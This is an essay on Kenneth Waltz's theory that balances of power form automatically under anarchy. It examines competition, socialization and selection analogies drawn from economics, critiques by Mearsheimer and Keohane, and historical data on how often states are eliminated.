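# Competition and Socialization in Waltz's Theory of Automatic Balancing

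## What did Waltz mean by saying that balances of power form automatically?

Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013) was an American political scientist, and his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) is among the most widely taught books on relations between states. Its best-known argument concerns the balance of power, an outcome in which no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. Waltz argued that balances tend to form automatically, meaning whether or not anybody works for them. Diplomats and historians had written about such balances for centuries, usually as something that prudent rulers work to bring about.

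The older idea of a balance of power goes back at least to writers on the Italian city-states of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, according to Little (2007) in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*. People have used it to predict two different things. When one great power tries to dominate, the other great powers are supposed to ally against it, as they eventually did against Napoleon and Hitler. When one group of states allies, other states that fear the group are supposed to form a counter-alliance, creating two opposing blocs. An explanation of why balances form has to cover both kinds of alliance.

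### Anarchy, self-help and structure

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority exists above the states. It does not mean disorder. Eighteenth-century Europe had treaties, resident ambassadors and intermarried royal families, but when Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland in 1772, no court could order them to give it back.

Under anarchy, nobody is bound to rescue a state, so each state must rely on self-help to survive. States often promise to help each other, but no higher authority can enforce those promises. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, Ethiopia belonged to the League of Nations, which was founded after the First World War partly to protect its members from aggression. The League responded with economic sanctions that left out oil, and Italy annexed Ethiopia in May 1936.

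Waltz used "structure" to mean the arrangement of a system's units, as distinct from their internal characteristics. The units are the system's separate competitors, which in his book are states. In international politics, the structure consists of anarchy and the distribution of power among states. The United States and the Soviet Union fought on the same side until 1945. Germany's defeat left them far stronger than any other state, and each became the main danger to the other. In Waltz's view, that distribution of power explains much of the rivalry, and different leaders in Washington and Moscow would have faced much the same pressures. His 1988 article *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* describes his approach as adding the effects of structure to the explanations of traditional realism, the school that puts power and security at the centre of politics. He rejected the idea that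 an innate human lust for power is enough to cause war.

Balancing means acting against a stronger power. A state balances internally when it builds up its own strength, as the Soviet Union did by developing an atomic bomb, which it tested in 1949, four years after the first American test. It balances externally when it joins with others. After Alexander the Great died, several of the generals who had divided his empire combined against the strongest of them, Antigonus, and beat him at Ipsus in 301 BC. Waltz argued that even two rivals can balance each other, mostly by internal effort. He was rejecting a common view that a balance-of-power system needs at least three members because alliances can't shift between two.

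Balancing is something a state does, while a balance of power is an outcome. A state can balance energetically and still be overrun.

### The claim and its two conditions

Waltz began with deliberately simple assumptions about states. Each is a single actor that wants at least to preserve itself and at most to rule all the others, and each uses its means more or less sensibly. He wrote that balance-of-power politics prevail wherever the order is anarchic and the units in it wish to survive, with no further requirement. Balances of power then tend to form whether some or all states consciously aim for a balance or some or all aim for universal domination.

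Waltz claimed only that balances of power "tend" to form, and his claim requires few assumptions about states. Rulers need not be moderate or share a culture. There need not be a "balancer", a state that stands aside and then supports whichever side is losing, as writers often said Britain did. Waltz did not assume that every state behaves rationally, or even that every state wants to survive, since some may choose to merge with others while the rest keep competing. The assumption that states want to survive is also modest, because a state that wants wealth, glory or the spread of its religion must usually survive to get them. The two conditions do not involve territory or armies, so one can ask the same question about other competitors with no authority above them, including AI agents, though the conditions may not hold for them.

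States that all want domination can still end up with a balance. Suppose three states are roughly equal in strength and each wants to rule the other two. If one pulls ahead, each of the weaker states has a reason to arm or to join the other until the leader is checked, because neither will rule anything if the leader conquers it. If they succeed, nobody dominates, even though none of the three sought that outcome. The example shows only that a balance is possible. One of the weaker states might instead help the leader carve up the other, or stay out and let the other do the fighting, so Waltz needed some reason to think that such choices would not usually prevail.

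Waltz took his model from economics. When the firms in a market are making good profits, some cut their prices to win customers and earn more, and outsiders who see the profits enter the market and do the same. Prices fall until they just cover costs, including an ordinary return on the owners' capital. Profit in the economist's sense is then zero, even though every firm was trying to maximise it. It would be a mistake to infer from this result that firms follow a rule of earning nothing, and Waltz thought that students of diplomacy had been making the same mistake.

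The comparison shows that a regular outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, but it is weaker support for the claim that the outcome in world politics will be a balance. Economists derive the zero-profit result for markets with many sellers and easy entry, whereas great powers are few and new ones seldom appear. Firms can also escape the result, at least for a while, by agreeing to keep prices up. The analogy is therefore consistent with Waltz's conclusion, but the conclusion needs a separate argument.

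The American record in the twentieth century shows more clearly what Waltz meant. As Little recounts, American leaders had long treated the balance of power as a bad European habit. President Polk said in the 1840s that it could have no application in North America. After the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted it to be "the great game, now for ever discredited", and put his hopes in the League. In 1943 Francis Sayre, a State Department official, was still arguing that no peace built on a balance of power lasts. Within a few years the United States was one side of a global balance, despite decades of official hostility to the idea. Once the Cold War began, however, American policy-makers did start to think in terms of a balance and plan for it, so this is not a pure example of a balance forming without intent.

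Waltz's claim is conditional. Two decades after the book, when critics argued that the end of the Cold War had made it obsolete, Waltz agreed in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* that a theory no longer applies if the conditions it assumes have changed. He then asked what sort of change would be deep enough. On his own terms, it would have to affect anarchy or states' wish to survive, not just diplomatic practice.

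### Hume, Morgenthau and the charge of mistaking a result for a motive

Waltz rejected a tradition in which a balance of power depends on statesmen who want one. One of his examples was the Scottish philosopher David Hume, whose 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power* described a "maxim" of preserving the balance. Hume thought this maxim so close to common sense that the ancients could not have missed it altogether. He noted that the Athenians kept joining the weaker side, which he called "the lighter scale". They supported Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won the battle of Leuctra, then immediately switched to the Spartan side.

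Hume's counter-example was Rome, which subdued its neighbours one after another without ever facing a general coalition. He thought this happened because rulers didn't understand the principle of balancing. Philip of Macedon stayed neutral while Rome and Carthage fought for what Hume considered universal empire, and then allied himself with Hannibal, who was winning. Massinissa, a North African king, helped the Romans when a simple treaty with Carthage would have kept them out of Africa. Hume found only one prince in Roman history who seems to have grasped the principle, Hiero of Syracuse, a Roman ally who still sent help to Carthage so that no single power would be left unopposed. On this account, balances form only where rulers understand the principle. Waltz could not explain Rome that way, since its neighbours lived under anarchy and presumably wished to survive.

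Hans Morgenthau, a German-born scholar whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) shaped the subject in America after the Second World War, was another of Waltz's examples. Little finds two dynamics in that book. In one, states pile up power and allies against each other, which Morgenthau thought "crude and unreliable" as a source of order. In the other, they restrain themselves because they accept the balance as a common framework. Morgenthau placed the golden age of the balance between the end of the Thirty Years' War in 1648 and the French Revolution of 1789, when Europe's princes and diplomats belonged to a single aristocratic society with shared manners and morals. He pointed to the peace of 1783, when Britain had lost its American colonies to an overwhelming coalition but the victors did not try to crush it by taking Canada as well.

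Waltz objected that this way of thinking mistakes a result for a motive. Observers see that balances keep forming, assume that someone intended them, and then treat balancing as a rule that statesmen must follow. If Waltz was right, the rule is unnecessary. Some rulers may follow it, but balances should form even among rulers who have never heard of it.

Waltz drew the contrast too sharply. Morgenthau also called the balance "a necessary outgrowth of power politics", a phrase that opens the summary of Little's chapter on *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations*, and the first of his two dynamics doesn't require anyone to want equilibrium. Hume is even closer to Waltz in places. He conceded that the Greek cities may have fought more for the honour of leading than from any calculation about power, but he said that whether "jealous emulation or cautious politics" moved them, the result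 was the same, and every city that got ahead met a confederacy against it. He even thought the Greek balance fairly secure "of itself", because the cities were small and sieges were hard. This is very nearly an automatic balance, described two centuries before Waltz. Waltz added an attempt to make a general theory of it and to state how little it requires.

What rulers said cannot settle which of the two views fits the historical record. Morgenthau himself warned that states profess an interest in equilibrium to disguise their wish for hegemony, meaning domination of the system, and Little cites the historian Paul Schroeder to the same effect on eighteenth-century Britain and Russia. Little also reports that a writer named Sofka challenges the whole picture of princely self-restraint. Sofka argues that the great powers of that century wanted hegemony, and often hoped to dismember their chief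 rival, but lacked the resources. If so, Morgenthau's golden age is a better example for Waltz than for Morgenthau, because the great powers all sought domination and the outcome was a balance. But general weakness is also a less interesting explanation than balancing, since a would-be conqueror can run out of money without meeting resistance from anyone.

### What the theory does not predict

Waltz acknowledged that his theory concerns outcomes for the system and does not predict what a particular state will do next, because a state's policy depends on its own politics and leaders as well as its position in the system. He thought expecting the theory to explain one government's move on a given day was like expecting the law of gravitation to explain the path of a falling leaf.

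Waltz also did not predict that a balance would last. He expected that if a balance was upset, it would form again in some way, perhaps with different members on each side. A balance is also not the same as peace. Waltz observed that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, while many blame the Second on the failure of some states to combine against an alliance that had upset the balance.

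The theory's most awkward omission is timing. In October 1879 Germany and Austria-Hungary signed the Dual Alliance, in which each promised to help the other if Russia attacked. France and Russia had the most to fear from it, so a believer in balancing would expect them to form a counter-alliance. They did not conclude one until 1894, and Waltz raised this gap of some fifteen years as a difficulty. Historians can explain the delay well enough. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, worked to keep France isolated, and Russia had its own treaties with Germany for most of the 1880s, the last of which lapsed in 1890 after Bismarck's successors declined to renew it. An autocratic tsar also had little liking for a republic. But these are all facts about particular governments and their diplomacy, which Waltz had set aside.

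Waltz read the episode as support for his theory. A republic and an autocracy had strong domestic reasons to stay apart, and they allied anyway, which suggests that the pressure on them was real. But the theory sets no deadline for a balance to form, and Waltz admitted that so loose a prediction is difficult to falsify. If the alliance had come in 1904, a defender could have said that the balance was merely slow, and for a long time a late balance looks the same as one that will never form. The only way to tighten the prediction is to ask how strong the pressures that are supposed to produce balances are, and how fast they act.

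The immediate cause of the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894 was fear of Germany, which led ministers and generals to negotiate a treaty. Waltz held that balances also tend to form among rulers who misjudge the danger or want the whole continent for themselves. His theory therefore has to explain what produces a balance when nobody needs to intend one.

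## How are competition and socialization supposed to produce balancing without intent?

Waltz's answer begins with the idea that the structure of a system works as a selector. He explained this by starting from two more familiar ways of holding results steady. The liver keeps blood sugar within a certain range even though people eat very different things, and a progressive income tax narrows the gap between incomes even though people differ in skill and luck. Anyone can examine a liver or a tax code. Waltz wrote in *Theory of International Politics* that a market or an international system also narrows the range of results, but no organ or official does the narrowing. Instead, conditions in the system reward some ways of acting and punish others.

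Structure is a set of conditions and cannot act by itself, so Waltz wrote that it affects behaviour indirectly, through competition among states and through their socialization. By "the structure selects" he meant only that those who follow accepted and successful practices rise to the top more often and are likelier to stay there. A ruler need not notice the structure, and one who does may still ignore it and take the consequences.

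### Competition and the shoe shops

Waltz illustrated competition with shoe shops, which tend to cluster in the same part of a town. More shoppers notice a shop in the right place, so owners who choose such a site make money, whatever their reason for choosing it, and owners who choose a bad one tend to close. After some years most of the remaining shops stand close together, and no owner needs to have planned the cluster or to understand why it is profitable. Waltz thought that a political scientist who noticed the cluster would guess that the town had a law about where shoe shops may go, or that the owners had studied the economics of location, but neither guess is justified.

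The example depends on several conditions that Waltz did not state. Some owners must happen to open in the right place, because closures can only remove sites that somebody has tried. Shops must also stay where they are, and a bad site must lose a shop enough money to outweigh other influences on its survival, such as rent and the quality of its shoes. The same requirements apply to states. If a country's foreign policy reverses with every change of government, conquering the country does not remove a policy from the system the way bankruptcy removes a badly placed shop.

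When Waltz moved from shoe shops to firms in general, he added imitation to the mechanism, so a pattern could form without losing firms having to close. He wrote that the "rationality" of the more successful competitors regulates a competitive system. He put the word in quotation marks because he meant only that some firms do better than others, whether through intelligence, hard work or dumb luck. Less successful firms then either emulate them or "fall by the wayside".

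In both versions, a practice becomes common because of its consequences. Waltz took this reasoning from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. It needs a feedback loop, in which the result of a practice makes the practice more likely to persist or spread. Otherwise, an effect would seem to cause something that came before it. For the shoe shops, closures provide this feedback. To explain balances of power in the same way, a theory must show that balancing is good for states and that failing to balance affects what happens to them or what they do next.

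Waltz assumed that states want to survive, much as economists assume that firms want profit. He meant this as a useful simplification, not a description of what rulers think about.

### Socialization, from a quarrel to a dress code

Waltz begins his account of socialization with George and Martha, the married couple in Edward Albee's play *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, who spend a long night attacking each other in front of their guests. He relied on a study of the play by the psychologist Paul Watzlawick and two colleagues, who argued that examining George's character and then Martha's cannot explain the quarrel. Each responds to the other, and the quarrel so far shapes every response. Waltz observed that a person can sincerely intend to end an argument, say so, and still be drawn into continuing it.

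Rival states can be in a similar position. In his 1988 article, Waltz wrote that whatever states individually intend, their actions together yield arms races and alliances. One state arms for its own safety, and its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, which seems to confirm the first state's fear. Neither wants a balance, but both are now stronger, and neither has pulled far ahead. Of all Waltz's illustrations, the quarrel leads most directly to something like balancing, but only while both sides have the means to keep responding.

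His other example was a school where most of the teenagers dress alike. Nobody tells them to, and their parents often object. The group praises those who fit in and ridicules those who don't, until the deviants conform or leave, so the remaining members look much the same. Waltz concluded that socialization reduces variety, so that the members of a society differ more from each other than their behaviour suggests.

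Competition pushes the members of a system towards what succeeds, while socialization pushes them towards what is usual. Teenagers, for example, will wear what everybody else wears, even if the clothes are cold and expensive.

### Where imitation belongs

In Waltz's account, competition can make a firm or state copy a successful rival or fail, while socialization brings members of a group into line with its norms. He kept imitation and socialization separate when he listed his theory's predictions, expecting states both to imitate each other and to become socialized to their system. Many summaries of Waltz depart from this by assigning elimination to competition and imitation to socialization. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, writes that competition weeds out the unfit, while with socialization actors imitate the successful.

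Waltz is partly to blame for the confusion. In his discussion of socialization, he remarked in passing that groups have heroes and leaders whom the members emulate. He also called socialization and competition two aspects of one process, and wrote that competition pushes actors towards "the socially most acceptable and successful practices", as though acceptable and successful practices were the same.

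Competition and socialization can easily push states toward different behaviour. Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, points out in a note that if reckless states are common, socialization might well keep them reckless. A government that conforms to its neighbours' habits will balance if they balance, but if they are all seizing colonies that cost more than they bring in, it will probably seize them too. Socialization could therefore support balancing only where balancing was already the custom, and it could not explain how the custom began.

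Waltz illustrated competition with the Prussian general staff, the permanent body of trained officers who planned Prussia's wars. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, he wrote, the major continental powers and Japan quickly copied the staff system. Britain and the United States did not because, he argued, they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. He also cited Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who held around 1900 that Germany could challenge Britain at sea only with a fleet and a doctrine like Britain's.

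For socialization, Waltz looked for a government with strong internal reasons not to conform, and he chose the Bolsheviks. Leon Trotsky had said that as foreign minister he would issue some revolutionary proclamations and then close the ministry. But in 1922 Lenin sent Georgy Chicherin, who dressed and behaved like a traditional diplomat, to an international conference at Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. While there, Chicherin concluded a treaty at nearby Rapallo with Germany, the other outcast of European politics.

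The Bolsheviks, Waltz's main example of socialization, have little in common with the teenagers. Lenin led a poor and isolated state that needed trade and recognition, and he did not fear ridicule from other governments. Waltz himself explained the change in Bolshevik behavior by the pressures of competition and the risk that a state that refuses to follow the usual practices will be destroyed. On that explanation, the Bolsheviks changed because they had worked out the consequences of isolation.

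Rapallo is also the better example of balancing, because there two weak states drew together in the face of the powers that had won the First World War. A general staff, by contrast, is as useful for conquest as for resisting it, and Prussia had just used one to enlarge itself. Copying the staff made states more alike, but that did not in itself create a balance. It can contribute to one by removing the leader's advantage, since a France with a staff as good as Prussia's would be harder to beat a second time. But this works only if the threatened states manage to copy the practice and gain at least as much from it as potential conquerors do.

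### The debt to evolutionary economics

Waltz's claim that shoe-shop owners can "blunder along" and leave the market to select among them has precedents in economics. According to Rendall, evidence accumulated in the second quarter of the twentieth century that firms did not maximise their profits as textbooks assumed. Several people usually took part in each decision, managers had aims besides profit, and it was doubtful whether many firms could calculate the extra cost and revenue of selling one more item. Some economists responded by borrowing an idea from biology. If the market removed firms that behaved in the wrong way, the theory might give the right predictions even though its picture of the businessman was false.

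Armen Alchian set out the idea in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road that was could predict where people would still be driving the next day without knowing how the travellers had chosen. Alchian stressed that firms need some profit to survive, not the greatest possible profit. Chance was only part of his account, since he also expected firms to copy whatever the visibly successful ones had in common and to adapt by trial and error.

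A year later Stephen Enke made a similar point with houseflies, in a passage that Rendall quotes. On a cold night, nobody credits the flies inside a warm house with outstanding analytical ability, because equally clever flies are dying outside. Likewise, the businessmen who survive took a satisfactory course of action, but not necessarily the best one, and perhaps for the wrong reasons. Enke thought that survivors would come close to the best policy only where competition was intense and long-lasting. Economists could then predict as if every firm knew how to maximise its profits.

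Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) made the argument famous. Friedman suggested that the leaves on a tree are arranged roughly as if each leaf deliberately sought as much sunlight as possible, though none does, and that firms could be similar. Whatever determines a firm's decisions, even habit or chance, the firm will prosper and gain the resources to expand if those decisions happen to match a well-informed maximiser's, and otherwise it will lose resources. Friedman's version depends more on well-run firms growing and taking a larger share of the business than on other firms failing.

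Friedman was defending the use of unrealistic assumptions, and Waltz's critics noticed that Waltz needed the same defence. In *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, his introduction to a 1986 volume of debate on Waltz's book, Robert Keohane replied that using such assumptions is far from universally accepted in either the natural or the social sciences. He argued that it counts against a theory if one of its assumptions can be tested and turns out to be false.

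Waltz cited neither Alchian nor Enke nor Friedman in *Theory of International Politics*. Rendall finds this remarkable and considers their influence unmistakable, though he allows that it reached Waltz indirectly. The evidence is the close resemblance between their arguments and Waltz's. By the 1970s many scholars doubted that governments were rational or even acted as single decision-makers, and a selection argument offered a way around that doubt. It also removed the need to blame conflict on human nature. The older realism had paid a great deal of attention to statesmanship and decision-making, and Bessner and Guilhot (2015) suggest in *How Realism Waltzed Off* that Waltz was trying to recast realism in a liberal form.

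The borrowed argument holds only under certain conditions. Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that nothing about how firms form ensures that there will always be more of them than can survive, and that competition is rarely so intense that only the best adapted last. Rendall thinks the objection applies even more strongly to states. Waltz made the difficulty worse by saying that the right comparison for world politics was oligopoly, a market with only a few large sellers. In *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy*, Waltz (1996) explained that behaviour can be predicted precisely in a perfectly competitive economy, where someone who builds a better mousetrap soon finds every other mouse catcher using it. About oligopoly, he said, economists can say a good many useful things "but nothing for sure". Enke had expected selection to work well under intense competition among many firms, but Waltz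 relied on it in a setting where he admitted that the market leaves firms a good deal of freedom.

### Four channels

Waltz's examples involve at least four ways a practice can become common, and he moved between them without saying so. The distinction matters because they require very different things of rulers.

Elimination requires the fewest assumptions about rulers. If conquerors absorb the states that fail to balance and leave the others alone, balancing becomes more common even if no ruler learns anything. Rulers do not have to know that they are in a competition, or even want their states to survive, just as Alchian's travellers did not need a map. But conquest must be fairly frequent, and it must fall mainly on states that failed to balance. Critics have focused on this part of the argument because few states die.

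Practices can also spread without any state disappearing, if the states that follow them grow faster than the others. Here too, rulers need to know very little, provided that the state keeps the practice long enough to benefit from it. Keohane had argued that selection does not work when the death rate is low, and Waltz replied in the same 1986 volume that he could not see why. In industries with few firms, bankruptcies are rare but fortunes still rise and fall, and great powers likewise come and go. Rendall calls this a good reply and adds that the size of the units then matters more than their number, just as giants like Walmart define the retail market even though corner shops outnumber them.

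However, if successful states grow, the most successful will come closest to dominating the rest. Friedman could easily accept the same pattern among firms, because he was explaining why they look efficient. Waltz was trying to explain why no state ends up dominating the others, which requires the other states to respond to the leader's growth.

One way to respond to competition is imitation, which requires rulers to see which state is doing well, guess which of its practices is responsible, and be able to adopt it. After 1870 a French officer could credit Prussia's victory to its general staff, railways, conscription or steel guns, and copying the wrong one would have achieved little. Rulers must also want something the practice seems to offer, such as safety or prestige. They do not need to understand why it works or intend to create a balance.

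Imitation can spread a practice even when its spread harms the state that invented it. Rendall's example is modern nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germans copied it, and a united, nationalistic Germany eventually eclipsed France. Mearsheimer reports that Waltz himself doubted how well states learn, remarking at a 2008 conference in Aberystwyth that "state learning is not impressive". If that is true, it weakens imitation in particular, because the other channels depend less on drawing the right lessons from another state's success.

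The last channel is anticipation of punishment. A government sees what is likely to happen if it does nothing, and it acts first. Anticipation is by far the fastest of the four channels because no state has to die or provide a model to copy, but it requires a ruler who wants the state to survive, notices the danger and connects it with a remedy. China entered the Korean War in 1950 as American-led forces approached the Yalu River, on its border. Waltz wrote in his 1986 reply that almost any Chinese government would have done the same if able. He may well have been right, but selection plays no part in this explanation, which depends on what a sensible government would do in that position.

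Socialization, as Waltz described it, combines imitation with anticipation rather than adding a fifth channel. Teenagers, for example, copy what others wear and expect ridicule if they don't. Here, though, the reward is approval, which may have nothing to do with survival.

Waltz connected these processes to balances of power in one paragraph of *Theory of International Politics*. He wrote that in a self-help system those who do not help themselves, or do so less effectively than others, will suffer. He then appealed to anticipation, writing that "fear of such unwanted consequences stimulates states" to behave in ways that tend to create balances. In the next sentence he denied that the theory requires assumptions of rationality, and then he repeated that if some states do relatively well, others will emulate them or fall by the wayside, which is imitation or elimination. He seems to have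 regarded anticipation, imitation and elimination as one argument, but a defence of one will not necessarily support the others. For example, the fact that houseflies can survive without foresight does not show that anticipation can work without it, because a state that acts out of fear of the consequences has at least a little foresight.

### Can the theory do without rational states?

John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist whose own theory assumes that states are rational, takes Waltz's disclaimer literally. For Mearsheimer, a rational state is aware of its surroundings and thinks intelligently about how to survive. It considers what other states want and how they will react, compares likely costs and benefits, and looks beyond the immediate result. Such a state can still make terrible mistakes, because it rarely has complete information and its rivals have reasons to mislead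 it. In Mearsheimer's reading, Waltz also allows for great powers that often ignore relevant information and act foolishly, usually because domestic politics interferes. Napoleonic France, Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions, which Waltz's theory treats as a losing strategy.

Mearsheimer argues that Waltz cannot predict what great powers will do if they often act foolishly. Waltz accepted this and said he was explaining outcomes. But the great powers largely produce those outcomes together, so Mearsheimer doubts that a theory can reliably predict them without predicting how the powers behave. A foolish state may misread the danger, respond too late, or join the aggressor for a share of the spoils. The other great powers failed to balance effectively against Prussia between 1862 and 1870 and against Hitler in the 1930s. Mearsheimer also cites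 three cases collected by Stephen Van Evera in which no effective coalition formed and one state achieved hegemony: Rome, the Ch'in dynasty in ancient China, and the United States in the western hemisphere in the nineteenth century.

Unpredictable behaviour does not always lead to unpredictable outcomes. An economist can predict that the surviving shoe shops will cluster, even though nobody can say where the next owner will open. This works because there are many shops, so a few foolish owners don't change the pattern. World politics has rarely had more than about eight great powers at once, so the folly of one or two can decide the result. Mearsheimer's conclusion is therefore better supported than the general principle he draws it from. It applies most strongly to systems with few members, which are the ones Waltz cared about.

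Mearsheimer adds that reckless neighbours should change how even sensible states behave. A prudent government cannot count on deterring a reckless rival, or on its allies arriving in time. It would therefore be safer if it were much stronger than everyone else, and it might reasonably consider a preventive war. On this argument, rational fear leads some states to go beyond balancing and seek superiority. In his sentence about fear, Waltz assumes that the frightened state will act in a way that tends towards a balance, but he gave less support for that than for the fear itself.

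Mearsheimer treats Waltz as having given up the rationality assumption, but Keohane counts him among the realists who use it. Keohane objects that real governments do not calculate the costs and benefits of every option. They rely on rules of thumb and settle for results that are good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Keohane also pointed to findings that when units satisfice, the outcome for the system can differ substantially from what perfect maximisers would produce. If so, Waltz could not answer the objection by simply assuming that selection will turn roughly sensible states into a system that looks as if perfectly rational states had made it.

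Careful readers disagree about whether Waltz assumed rationality. An essay published by E-International Relations argues that the dispute between Mearsheimer and Waltz can't be resolved because they mean different things by the word, and this argument has considerable merit. In his reply to Keohane, Waltz claimed that the two differed over rationality only "semantically". He disliked the word because it suggests "nicely calculated decisions", which can't be expected of political leaders. He said instead that competition gives most states enough incentive to behave sensibly, and that they become "sensitive to costs", a phrase he took from Shai Feldman. He added that, for convenience, one could call this an assumption of rationality.

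So Waltz did make an assumption about how rulers think, though a weak one. His famous disclaimer is also narrower in full than when quoted in part. He wrote that the theory requires no assumptions of rationality "or of constancy of will on the part of all of the actors", which can naturally be read to mean that some states may be foolish as long as others are not. His reply to Keohane supports this reading. He wrote there that a state can behave as it pleases but will fare badly if some of the others are making reasonably intelligent decisions. Mearsheimer concedes in a note that Waltz's world must contain some savvy states if coalitions are to form against aggressors.

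This reading keeps the theory consistent but gives selection a smaller role. If enough states see danger and react to it, balances may form through ordinary foresight, which brings the theory closer to the traditional realism that Waltz wanted to replace. He conceded in the same reply that selection works less well when there are few competitors, and that one then needs to know more about each of them. By 1996 he was writing that his theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures dominate its internal disposition, "which seldom happens".

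Waltz's phrase "whether or not they wish to" still has a defensible meaning, because a state can want to survive without wanting a balance. Joseph Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in August 1939 and supplied Germany with grain and oil until the day it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. He then fought because Germany would otherwise have destroyed his state, not to preserve a European balance. The Soviet Union had never meant to join the coalition that stopped Hitler, but it was indispensable to it, and its army did more than any other to prevent German domination of the continent. The United States had been sending arms to Britain for months, which does look like deliberate balancing, but it entered the war only after Japan attacked it and Germany declared war on it.

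The same episode shows how little this guarantees. Mearsheimer asks what would have happened if Hitler had not attacked the Soviet Union. Germany would have kept control of much of Europe, including France, and Stalin's wish to survive would have given him no immediate reason to fight. The balance returned partly because Germany, the strongest state on the continent, attacked a country that had been helping it. A defender of Waltz could say that would-be conquerors usually overreach in the end. That may be true, but then the conqueror's folly would be the cause of the balance, whereas Waltz's theory attributes it to the pressure on other states.

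Selection may explain even the wish to survive. Waltz assumed this wish, but Rendall reads him as deriving states' concern for their security from selection, on the reasoning that those that neglect it tend to decline or disappear. If so, elimination could produce the cautious governments that later act from fear. Fear also needs some basis in experience. Rulers worry about what happens to weak and isolated states because they have seen it happen to Poland or Ethiopia, and would presumably worry less if careless states almost always escaped unharmed.

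## How often are states eliminated, and is failure to balance the reason?

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz called the death rate of states "remarkably low" and could name only four that had died involuntarily in the previous half century. He bet that countries such as Egypt, and perhaps even Uganda, were likelier than companies such as Ford and IBM to be around in a hundred years. The low death rate supports his argument that states would remain the main actors in world politics, but it fits his account of balancing much less well. That account compares states to shoe shops, which cluster because the badly placed ones close. If badly run states hardly ever disappear, the comparison loses much of its force.

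Why states are eliminated matters as much as how many are. If states were conquered at random, balancers and non-balancers would be eliminated at similar rates, and the survivors would be no more inclined to balance than the eliminated states had been.

### Counting state deaths

Tanisha Fazal, an American political scientist, observed in *State Death in the International System* (2004) that scholars often assumed survival to be the first goal of states but had not systematically studied how often states failed to survive. She set out to do so in that article and then in her book *State Death* (2007). She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state, and *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) uses much the same definition. A revolution or the loss of a province does not count as a state death, but a formal transfer of diplomacy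 to a foreign power does, even if the ruler keeps his palace and courts.

Counting how many states have been eliminated requires a list of the states that existed. Political scientists have mostly used the Correlates of War project's list, which begins in 1816. For the period before 1920, it includes only countries with at least half a million people and formal diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal explains how she loosened the diplomatic requirement for her book. She searched British and French archives for treaties of alliance, commerce or navigation, and accepted such a treaty with either country as recognition. This added a number of states and gave many others an earlier starting date.

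Fazal then used event history analysis, which estimates how states' characteristics affect the risk of death over time among those still alive. She focused on buffer states, which lie between two rivals, but also accounted for power, alliances and differences between the periods before and after the Second World War. Fazal reports that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others, that states almost never died through conquest or occupation after 1945, and that the relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous".

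### States and firms compared

Jason Sharman compares the survival of states with that of firms in *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015). Of 206 states that had existed at some time since 1815, fifty were conquered, but only fifteen disappeared for good. More than one in ten firms close every year.

Sharman's totals for states cover two centuries, so they need converting to a yearly rate. The 206 states did not all exist at the same time. The standard list has 23 members in 1820 and nearly 200 today, and a reasonable average is about 80. Eighty states over 200 years make 16,000 state-years, so fifty conquests is a rate of about 0.3 per cent a year. Counting only the fifteen permanent losses gives about 0.1 per cent. A firm's yearly risk of closing is therefore at least thirty times a state's risk of conquest, and at least a hundred times its risk of permanent conquest. An average of 60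 or 120 states would change the rates for states by about a third, but firms would still face a much higher risk.

Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of Fazal's book. This is compatible with these low rates, because a population that loses half its members over 190 years loses less than 0.4 per cent of them a year.

The rate has varied greatly over time. If all fifty conquests came before the end of 1945, and perhaps fifty states existed at any one time in that period, the yearly rate was nearer 0.8 per cent until then and has been close to zero since. Rendall, building on work by John Setear, describes long periods of low mortality before then, broken by waves of state deaths around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. A government in 1900 could look back on almost thirty years in which hardly any European state had died.

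Whether the relevant count of state deaths is fifty or fifteen depends on whether elimination has to remove states with bad policies permanently. If it does, the lower count is the relevant one. Fazal counts the Netherlands as having died in 1940, when Germany occupied it, but it was restored in 1945 with the same royal house and much the same institutions. It did not return to its prewar neutrality, and in 1949 it became a founding member of NATO. Conquest changed Dutch policy because the Dutch learned from it, whereas a bankrupt firm does not return with a better strategy.

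### The states that the list left out

All 23 states on the Correlates of War list for 1820 were in Europe or the Americas. The list included none in South or South-East Asia, although European governments had spent centuries fighting, trading and signing treaties with rulers there. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths tried to correct this omission in their 2025 book, *Before Colonization*. According to a review in the Asian Review of Books, they find about 219 states in 1820. Their total then falls until it matches the Correlates of War total around the First World War, when colonization was at its height.

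If the number of states fell from 219 in 1820 to about fifty in 1914, the average net loss was roughly 1.6 per cent a year, or five times the rate of conquest in Sharman's figures. The gross loss must have been higher, because new states kept appearing and some soon vanished, such as Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat, in what is now Afghanistan (1829–1863). The yearly rate can therefore be anything from 0.1 per cent to more than 1.6 per cent, depending on which polities and which deaths one counts. Even the top of that range is far below the rate for firms, but it is not negligible.

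The deaths of many of these states are also harder to date. Butcher and Griffiths distinguish "billiard balls", centralized states with clear borders, from "bull's-eyes", where a ruler's authority fades with distance from the capital and may overlap with a neighbour's. Cambodia paid tribute to both Siam and Vietnam in the early nineteenth century, so it is debatable how much control of its foreign policy it had left when France made it a protectorate in 1863. The ruler of Hyderabad, in southern India, gave up independent diplomacy in a treaty with the British East India Company in 1798, but his successors governed the country until 1948. Hyderabad died in 1798 by Fazal's definition, though ordinary usage would put its death in 1948.

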